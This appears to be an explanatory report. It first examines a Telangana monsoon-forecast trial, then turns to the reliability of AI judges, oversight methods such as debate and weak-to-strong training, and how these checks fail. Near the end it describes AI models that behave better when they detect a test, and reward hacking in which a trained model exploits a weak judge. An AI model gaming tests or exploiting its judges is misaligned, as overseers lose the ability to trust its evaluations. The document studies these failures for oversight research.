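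In a 2022 trial in the Indian state of Telangana, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025, *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*) randomly assigned 100 villages to receive a forecast of the monsoon's onset, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to receive neither. They assigned whole villages because neighbours might share the information, and surveyed five to ten farmers in each.

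The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany issued the forecast about 40 days before the rains. It correctly predicted that the monsoon would start between 11 and 19 June, followed by a dry spell until 29 June and then continuous rain.

Before giving the forecast, interviewers asked each farmer to distribute ten beans among roughly two-week periods to show when they thought the rains were likely to start. A later monsoon usually means a worse harvest, so the same forecast was bad news for farmers who expected early rain and good news for those who expected late rain. The table compares each third of the forecast group with similar farmers who received nothing.

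| Farmer had expected | Land cultivated | Spending on inputs | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rain | −22% | −9% | −$401 |
| Rain at about the forecast time | −3% | −4% | −$119 |
| Late rain | +21% | +31% | −$65 |

The clearest changes were the reduction in land in the top row (p = 0.003) and the increase in spending in the bottom row (p = 0.017). Farmers who had expected late rain also became 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop such as cotton. Insurance instead led farmers who expected early or average rain to invest more, and did not change the plans of those who expected late rain.

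The changes in planting did not lead to higher farm profits. Heavy floods hit Telangana in July, and more than half of the farmers reported losing crops to flooding or storms. Among farmers who reported no such losses and had expected late rain, those who received the forecast produced 57% more than those who did not. Their profits were about $500 higher, but the standard error was also about $500.

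Across all farmers who were offered the forecast, food consumption per person was 7% higher (p = 0.04), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes. Savings minus debts were $184 higher (p = 0.21). An index combining five measures of economic well-being rose by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048). The trial is strong evidence that farmers act on a forecast they trust, but weaker evidence that the forecast made them better off.

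### The World Bank's $560

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), released in August, uses Telangana as an example of what AI can do for farmers. According to the passage quoted in Telangana Today (2026), "an AI weather forecasting system" led some farmers to spend up to a third more and others to save up to $560 net. An article on the website of EPIC India, part of the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, links the figure to the 250-village trial.

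The spending claim agrees with the research. The $560 matches an early draft of *Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), which reports that savings minus debts rose by $566 among the third of farmers who had expected early rain, mainly because they owed less. This was an average, not the most that any farmer saved, and its 95% interval runs from about −$13 to $1,144. In the same draft, these farmers' farming profits fell by about $1,225. The October 2025 version gives a figure of $184 for all farmers, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

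The forecast came from the Potsdam method, which looks for statistical tipping points in climate data from the months before the monsoon. This method counts as AI only if the term covers statistical prediction in general. The trial is still relevant to AI forecasts, because farmers would presumably respond to a similar message from an AI model. But the trial provides no evidence that an AI model would have predicted the right date.

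Retellings have added further errors. The article on EPIC India's website states that some farmers cut their costs by up to a third when the forecast was favourable, but they spent about a third more.

### What one good season can show

Usefulness and calibration are separate properties, so a trial that finds a benefit doesn't show that the stated probabilities are right. A forecaster who says 90% when the right figure is 70% may still help farmers choose a better sowing date. Climatology can be perfectly calibrated and still give experienced farmers no new information.

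The Telangana trial covered 250 villages but only one monsoon. All the farmers in the forecast group received the same prediction, and it was right. The p-values account for differences between villages, but not between years. In back-tests on 1965 to 2015, the forecast was correct 73% of the time. Someone who thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 73% or 50% should be only 59% confident in the higher figure after one correct season.

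The trial also measured only the effects of a correct forecast, so nobody knows what farmers would have lost from a wrong one. If a correct forecast is worth G to a farmer and a wrong one costs L, the average benefit at 73% accuracy is 0.73G − 0.27L, which is negative if L is more than 2.7 times G. A farmer who borrows to plant cotton and then waits three weeks for rain could plausibly lose that much.

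The 2022 monsoon was also average, and the forecast predicted an average onset. This helped the researchers compare farmers with different expectations, but climatology would have given nearly the same date. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from reminding farmers when the rains usually start. A future trial could test this by giving a third group of villages only the usual onset dates, and by running for several seasons that include early and late monsoons.

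People can become too confident after one success. Burlig and colleagues found that farmers' trust in the forecast rose substantially over the season. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) reports that the AI forecasts India sent to farmers in 2025, their first year, predicted an unusual dry period early that summer. Tests on past seasons are better evidence of accuracy because they cover many monsoons. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) evaluates six AI models on local monsoon onset dates in India and notes that nobody had systematically benchmarked such forecasts before.

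OpenAI Foundation cites the Telangana trial and two others as promising evidence for its forecasting programme. The trials support the claim that farmers use forecasts, but a trial in India can't show whether the programme's own forecasts will be accurate enough in East Africa, which can be checked with rain gauges.

### Scoones's criticism of prediction

Scoones doubts that better prediction is the right remedy. He distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't, and argues that treating uncertainty as risk leads to false confidence. He writes that when drought, heat and other hazards combine, nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, so early warning and insurance cannot work as their promoters assume. He thinks farmers have good reason to distrust warnings. They compare official forecasts with their own experience, the direction of the wind and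 the behaviour of animals. He wants governments to support both that kind of judgement and AI.

He accepts that the Indian trials appear to show that predictions can help farmers. The trials also suggest that a forecast can be useful without replacing farmers' judgement or removing all uncertainty. In Telangana, farmers who received the forecast combined it with what they already believed instead of simply adopting its date. On average, their expectations ended up only 26% closer to the actual onset than those of farmers without the forecast. They then made different decisions about land, crops and spending.

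The July floods, however, support Scoones's warning. The forecast was right about when the rains would start but gave no information about the floods that followed. Farmers who had invested more because of the forecast had more to lose in the floods.

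## AI models as judges of other AI models

Having people grade a language model's answers is slow and expensive, as is weighing a harvest, which takes several visits to a field. Developers therefore often use a second language model to judge the answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write that judges are used to score benchmarks, filter training data, supply rewards during training and monitor models in use. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, think people may come to rely more on judges because the mistakes of more capable models are harder to find.

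Someone who trusts an answer because two models agree on it is making the same inference as someone who trusts a rainfall total because two satellite products show it. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, sets out the algebra. Write y for the correct value, c for an error that both models share, and e₁ and e₂ for the errors specific to each. The models' answers are

x₁ = y + c + e₁ and x₂ = y + c + e₂

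and the difference between them is

x₁ − x₂ = e₁ − e₂

Subtracting one answer from another cancels both the correct value and the shared error, c, so comparing the answers gives no information about the size of c. Triple collocation has the same weakness. In Massari and colleagues' test, it made the best rainfall source look like the worst because two satellite products had errors in common.

### Two judges that are each wrong on 20% of items

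Suppose two judges mark answers as right or wrong, and each makes a mistake on 20% of them. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of items on which both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With independent errors this is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.5 |
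|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Judges disagree | 32% | 16% |
| Error rate when they agree | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| Share of the first judge's errors that the second exposes | 80% | 40% |

The correlated judges agree on 84% of items, compared with 68% for independent judges, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Agreement lowers the error rate from 20% to 14% for correlated judges and to 6% for independent ones.

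An evaluator without labels sees only that the two judges agree on 84% of items. If she assumes that they are equally accurate and make errors independently, she solves 2p(1 − p) = 0.16 and concludes that each is wrong on 8.8% of items. Her assumptions also imply that fewer than 1% of the agreed verdicts are wrong, when the true figure is 14%.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses two public sets of results, one with answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions and the other with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

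In the larger group of models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong options at random. In the smaller group they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models look as if they shared an error. But neither explanation easily accounts for why models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

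Matching matters because two judges can both be wrong without agreeing. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that a confident consensus can be wrong only if one particular wrong answer attracts most of the votes. Suppose the two judges in the example answer four-option questions and are both wrong on 12% of them. If they chose among the wrong options at random, 5% of their agreed answers would be wrong. At the 60% matching rate, 9% would be wrong.

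Kim and colleagues then made one model the judge by using its answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judge scored models less accurate than itself too high, especially those from the same company, and scored more accurate models too low. A hypothetical set of 100 questions shows why. The judge answers 80 correctly, and when it and another model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

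| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 90 |
| Both correct | 55 | 76 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 6 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 9 | 3.6 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 79.6 |

The weaker model gains nine points for mistakes that the judge also made and loses five for correct answers where the judge was wrong. The stronger model gains 3.6 and loses 14. Such a judge would hide most of the difference between a model as good as itself and a much better one. This is a serious problem for anyone using current models to evaluate future ones.

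### Similar models get better marks

Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so Goel and colleagues built a measure of similarity that allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 65.3%. If they agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Zero means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

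Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. They measured similarity between models separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Part of this is legitimate, since better models deserve higher marks and also resemble a good judge more. But when they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

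Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the researchers don't know its cause. If the trend continues, a judge from another company will become a weaker check as models improve.

### Larger panels

Adding AI judges helps less than their number suggests because their errors are correlated, just as a hundred neighbouring rain gauges are worth only a few independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the formula used earlier for weather stations gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or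 about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of AI models. But this comparison is biased in people's favor because their majority view defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them make doesn't count as a mistake.

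A panel can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed each of them. Asking the same model repeatedly is usually less helpful, as Ding (2026) shows in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* with 50 attempts per question. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its runs. That answer was wrong in 48% of those runs, only slightly below the model's overall error rate of 52%.

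Even the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models on a panel are wrong on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Voting can't correct such failures, even if the votes are weighted, because it can't select an answer that none of the models gave. However, 17 problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would count against every model.

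### Judges with a different design

The studies by Kim and Goel and their colleagues tested models that are now at least about two years old, and mostly compared one text-generating model with another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested newer models, including decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. The two decision models they tested, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were often about as accurate as three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and were far cheaper.

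Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether the two kinds of judge make different mistakes by taking each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded essays, dialogues and answers. For each decision model, this gave 84 errors and 252 verdicts on them from the three language models.

| Decision model | Its confident errors that language models repeated | Expected if independent |
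|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected figures are high because they already account for each language model's general tendency to give that wrong mark. Using more expensive language models made little difference for Jev, as they still repeated its errors 94.8% of the time. Letting a decision model answer first and send uncertain cases to a language model didn't help much either. With the three cheaper language models, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight.

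Some of these may not be real errors. Among items that several people had graded, the graders disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The judges also used criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch had written, while the human graders used each benchmark's original instructions. If the new criteria left out a convention that the graders followed, judges of any design would miss it.

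### Reading a model's internal state

A model may represent a fact correctly internally and still give the wrong answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana therefore tested whether two models share fewer errors internally than in their answers, using 15 models and claims from five datasets. They read each model's internal state with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims to recognise which internal patterns go with true statements. They adjusted the thresholds so that the same share of claims counted as true under both the answers and the probes.

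| | Models' answers | Internal probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both models accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from their error rates | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, and their remaining errors were no more independent than the errors in the models' answers. The probes also learned from labelled data, while the models answered without that training, so some of the improvement probably comes from the labels.

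Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Improving accuracy can help more than reducing correlation. If two judges each err 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err on 12% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.4 reduces this to 10.4%, while keeping it at 0.5 and lowering each judge's error rate to 15% reduces it to 8.6%.

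The team could prove some shared errors without labels by using a consistency check. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that 61 is smaller than 72, they must share an error. The check exposed 30 to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. In most of the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so it did not contradict itself.

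### Where disagreement does flag errors

Disagreement can still be useful, because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the first model's answer. They measured, without needing labels, how improbable the second model found the words and how uncertain it was about what should come next.

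The table compares the better of these two signals with the first model's own uncertainty. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | First model's own uncertainty | Second model's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
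| Trivia with a source text (TriviaQA) | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Trivia without a source text | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The second model clearly helped on exam questions, where models are often confidently wrong, but hardly helped on trivia. Having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers worked much better in mathematics, with a score of 0.90, but required more computation.

A more accurate checker helped on trivia, where the average score was 0.78 for pairs far apart in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs close together. One pair of nearly equal models scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to gaps in knowledge that the two models shared. On exam questions, the size of the accuracy gap made no difference. One of the best exam results was 0.90, from a Qwen model checking an OLMo model of the same size, though the Qwen model was also about 15 percentage points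 more accurate. None of the tests used a checker weaker than the model it was checking, a situation that people supervising a highly capable AI system may face.

These results are compatible with strongly correlated errors. In the two-judge example, using disagreement to flag the first judge's mistakes would score 0.80 if the judges' errors were independent and 0.65 if their correlation were 0.5. In the correlated case, a reviewer who checked every disagreement would catch 40% of the first judge's mistakes and miss the other 60%, because the judges agree on those verdicts.

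### Checks whose errors have a different cause

A second judge doesn't have to be the most accurate one available if its errors have a different cause from the first judge's, as with the soil-moisture sensor in the rainfall comparison. Suppose the first judge is wrong on 20% of items and the second is wrong on 30%, for unrelated reasons. The second judge exposes 70% of the first judge's errors, compared with 40% for the more accurate partner with correlated errors. When the two judges agree, they are wrong 10% of the time, compared with 14% for the pair with correlated errors.

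The obvious way to check computer code is to run it. On 7.9% of the coding tasks that Chen graded this way, every model tested failed. A panel of those models might have approved some of the faulty programs, but running the programs showed that they didn't work. The tests have to come from somewhere other than the model that wrote the program. If that model misread the request and also writes the tests, the program may pass them all and still do the wrong thing.

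A check can also use evidence that the original models did not see. Gun had four models search 15,600 annual company reports for loan conditions that set a numerical limit, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four read the same automatically selected passages, which typically made up about an eighth of a document. Gun then had other language models read a sample of the reports in full. Where the original four had agreed that there was no such limit, the full text contained one in about 5% of cases, or about 1% under a narrower definition. Gun traced 16 of these misses. Some limits were outside the selected passages, and the shared instructions or later processing excluded others. None of the 16 occurred because all four models overlooked a condition they should have reported. The new readers were also language models and may have missed some limits, but they could find errors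 that came from the shared procedure.

An evaluator can check a claim about the physical world by taking a measurement. If two models estimate from the same hazy satellite image that a field will yield 1 t/ha, asking a third model to judge from that image adds little. Weighing the harvest would show whether the estimate is right, because haze does not affect a scale.

Human judgments can reveal biases that models share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how model judges and people rated the wordiness of the same answers. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with answer length, and people's ratings 0.44. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' mistakes in 100 mathematics tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.76 to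 0.78 with one another but 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels human experts had agreed on. Judging each source's reliability by its agreement with the others would have ranked the human experts last.

Human graders can also share a language model's errors, because the models were trained on human writing and can repeat common misconceptions. People make other mistakes too. They are most useful as graders where they have knowledge that the models lack, or can look up a source that was not available to the models.

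Outside checks are expensive, but *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) explains that evaluators can estimate and correct a judge's systematic error using a sample of human labels, much as the 50 crop cuts were used for a yield model. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

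Some of those checks should go to randomly chosen answers on which the judges agree. If 14% of the agreed verdicts are wrong, as in the example, 20 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. At the 5% rate in Gun's company reports, the same chance would require about 60 checks.

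## Testing an oversight method where the answers are known

An evaluator can measure how often AI judges agree on a wrong answer only if someone can recognise the right one, and for some tasks nobody can. Researchers therefore test a checking method on problems whose answers they know and, if it works, use it on problems whose answers they don't. For rainfall, Massari and colleagues tested triple collocation against American gauges and then applied it worldwide. Researchers in scalable oversight take the same approach with methods for supervising AI.

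### Sandwiching, weak-to-strong training and debate

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts use an AI model on a task they couldn't do or check alone, and an expert then evaluates the result. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the measure of success is how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision. Cotra proposed such experiments in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues ran an early one in 2022. People helped by a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone.

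Weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the human supervisor with a small model. The small model labels the data, and a larger one learns from those labels, mistakes included. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the usual score:

gap recovered = (A_student − A_weak) / (A_ceiling − A_weak)

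A_weak is the small model's accuracy, A_student is the large model's accuracy after learning from the small one, and A_ceiling is the large model's accuracy after learning from the true answers. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the large model has recovered 0.75 of the gap between A_weak and A_ceiling. A negative score means the large model ended up less accurate than the small one.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks one. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, often an assigned one that is wrong half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that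 in early experiments, debate beat consultancy when only the debaters could read the source text. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered on their own.

### Debate experiments in 2025 and 2026

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the basic debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. AI judges did the same.

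| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Part of the human judges' improvement only brought them up to the 50% they would have got by guessing. Their final 57.6% could still be chance, because the percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, gave a clearer improvement, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

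*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also found that debate improved people's accuracy, by 6.9%. But AI judges imitating particular people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Debate helped people in both studies, but the results differ on how far AI judges can be trusted.

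Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

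In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues sensibly suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a critic, although five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But testing whether the critic is better than the judge requires knowing the right answers, so people can't make that comparison on the tasks where they would most want a critic.

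### When checking an AI makes the answer worse

Debate experiments often assign a model the wrong answer half the time. In practice, a supervisor usually faces a model that is right most of the time, and the supervisor knows this. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied that situation. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and people in the study had good reason to believe the model.

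In the first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person guessed, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right three times in four.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People before the discussion | 55% |
| People after the discussion | 71% |
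| The model alone | 75% |

The discussion helped, but people would have done better by accepting every answer from the model. Half of them first read arguments for both sides, which did not improve their accuracy overall. The arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong, where a supervisor matters most, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, while the model was again right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

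A supervisor might do better by concentrating on the cases where the model is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated the accuracy of text better than the model did when its confidence was low, and worse when it was high. Dividing the work this way can give better results than either people or the model alone, but choosing the confidence cut-off also requires cases with known answers. This division also means that nobody reviews the model's confident mistakes.

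### From known answers to unknown ones

The argument for using a tested method on unchecked cases has four steps:

1. The method gave accurate results where the answers were known.
2. It did so because certain conditions held, such as independent errors.
3. The same conditions hold where the answers are unknown.
4. The method's results there are therefore accurate too.

An evaluator can measure the first step directly and test the second by breaking a condition on purpose. Massari and colleagues did this by putting two related satellite products in one triplet, and the ranking failed. The third step is the weakest because checking it often requires the answers that are missing.

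For rainfall, the condition most likely to change is the independence of the sources' errors. Many balloons and stations correct a reanalysis over the United States, but there are few over central Africa, so satellite measurements may influence it more there. If some of those measurements come from the microwave instruments behind the satellite rainfall products, the reanalysis and those products could share errors in Africa that they did not share in the United States, and the calculation would not reveal this.

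In the American test, triple collocation matched the gauges less well in the central states, where gauges are sparser. Massari and colleagues attribute the weaker match to the gauge data, which is plausible, but with so few gauges it is hard to rule out that the method itself did worse there.

Recchia and colleagues found a similar weakness in the 2022 sandwiching experiment when they reanalysed its data. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that many successful participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. The experiment therefore succeeded partly because of an advantage that disappears as models improve, which is when people will most need the method.

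Weak-to-strong training has failed to transfer in several ways. Jeon and colleagues had a small model learn from ordinary photographs and then label distorted ones, which it had not been trained on, for a larger model. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the larger model ended up less accurate than the small model.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine Claude agents that searched for better ways to do weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers had recovered 0.23 of the gap on a dataset of chat responses after seven days, and the agents recovered 0.97 after five. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that when the team tried the methods on other tasks, the best one recovered 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. Another recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse.

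Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had recovered 0.78 in the original test, so nobody seems to have tried the 0.97 method at that scale.

One method failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's own untrained answers, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. Another failed in production because it relied on the strong model already having clear preferences between responses, and its preferences on the production data were weak. An evaluator can detect weak preferences without knowing the right answers, but would find it harder to notice strong preferences for wrong answers.

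The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, which no one could do where the answers are unknown. They therefore used the true answers to choose a method meant to work without them. Hoogelander and colleagues' rainfall study had the same limitation because it used stations to choose among assumptions about shared errors.

Testing in several domains helps, as Anthropic recommends, but a few successes leave considerable uncertainty about the next domain. Even if a method works in all ten test domains, and the next one is a random draw from the same population, the failure rate could be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). That limit doesn't apply to a place without gauges or a task that no expert can check, because neither is a random draw.

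### When experts can only rule answers out

An expert who can't identify the right answer may still recognise a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but confident that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments.

Each question has K options, and each option has its own specialist. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. If the answer is no, every wrong option was equally likely to be the one ruled out.

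Let A be the AI's accuracy and q the share of these questions on which it avoids the rejected option. When the AI is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, so it avoids the rejected one with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If an AI avoids the rejected option on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

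Each rejection contains less information than a true answer, so the evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections as true answers to get an equally precise estimate, where K is the number of options per question and A is the AI's accuracy. That is about four times as many for an AI that is right on 70% of four-option questions, and 71 times as many for one that is right on 20% of 16-option questions.

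Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on standard benchmarks. The first two estimates in the table each use 300 labels, or 120 for GPQA. The combined estimate adds K − 1 rejections for every true answer. The figures after ± are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | All true answers | Sample of true answers | Rejections only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
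| MedQA (medical exams) | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |

Estimates from rejections alone were close to the full result but much less certain. They were of little use for the task of sorting a small set of Japanese company reports into 16 industries, where the estimate was 10.8% with a standard deviation of 16.5 points.

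Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so the experiments tested the algebra but not whether specialists can reliably rule out options. If 2% of the rejected options were actually correct, and these mistakes were unrelated to the AI's answers, the method would estimate a true accuracy of 70% as 66% with four options and 50% with 16. Measuring how often specialists make such mistakes requires questions with known answers, and specialists may make more mistakes on harder questions.

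Some checks have a guarantee that does not depend on past performance. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an AI that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of 50 requirements, checking one at random exposes the problem 2% of the time, however persuasively the AI argues. Repeating the check raises the chance of finding the problem. The guarantee comes from the random choice, as it does when a surveyor picks fields by lottery. But it also assumes a limit on how often the person checking makes mistakes, and the theory doesn't provide that limit.

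### Where AI differs from rain

Some AI models can tell a test from ordinary use, and they may behave better during the test than afterwards. Their scores would then overstate how well they behave when people rely on them. Researchers studying rainfall don't have to consider this possibility, because installing a gauge doesn't change how rain falls.

Rainfall also has a definite value even when nobody has measured it, whereas many questions that people ask AI have no definite answer, such as whether a summary is fair or a policy is wise. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc exclude statements without a definite truth value from their theory. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studies debates on subjective questions. Researchers can measure which side persuades the judge in these debates, but there is no right answer to check the judge's decision against.

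Weather evaluators can use physics for some checks that work everywhere, such as whether the total amount of air falls during a forecast. No comparable law connects an AI model's accuracy in mathematics with its accuracy in assessing a research plan.

Training against a check can make it less reliable in either field. Once Google had trained WeatherNext 3 on IMERG, a good score against IMERG became weaker evidence that the model's rainfall forecasts were accurate. The problem can be worse with AI judges, because training rewards any answer the judge accepts, including wrong answers that exploit its weaknesses.

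In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward and keeping the true answers for evaluation. As training continued, the rewards kept rising while the trained model's accuracy fell and the weaker model got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

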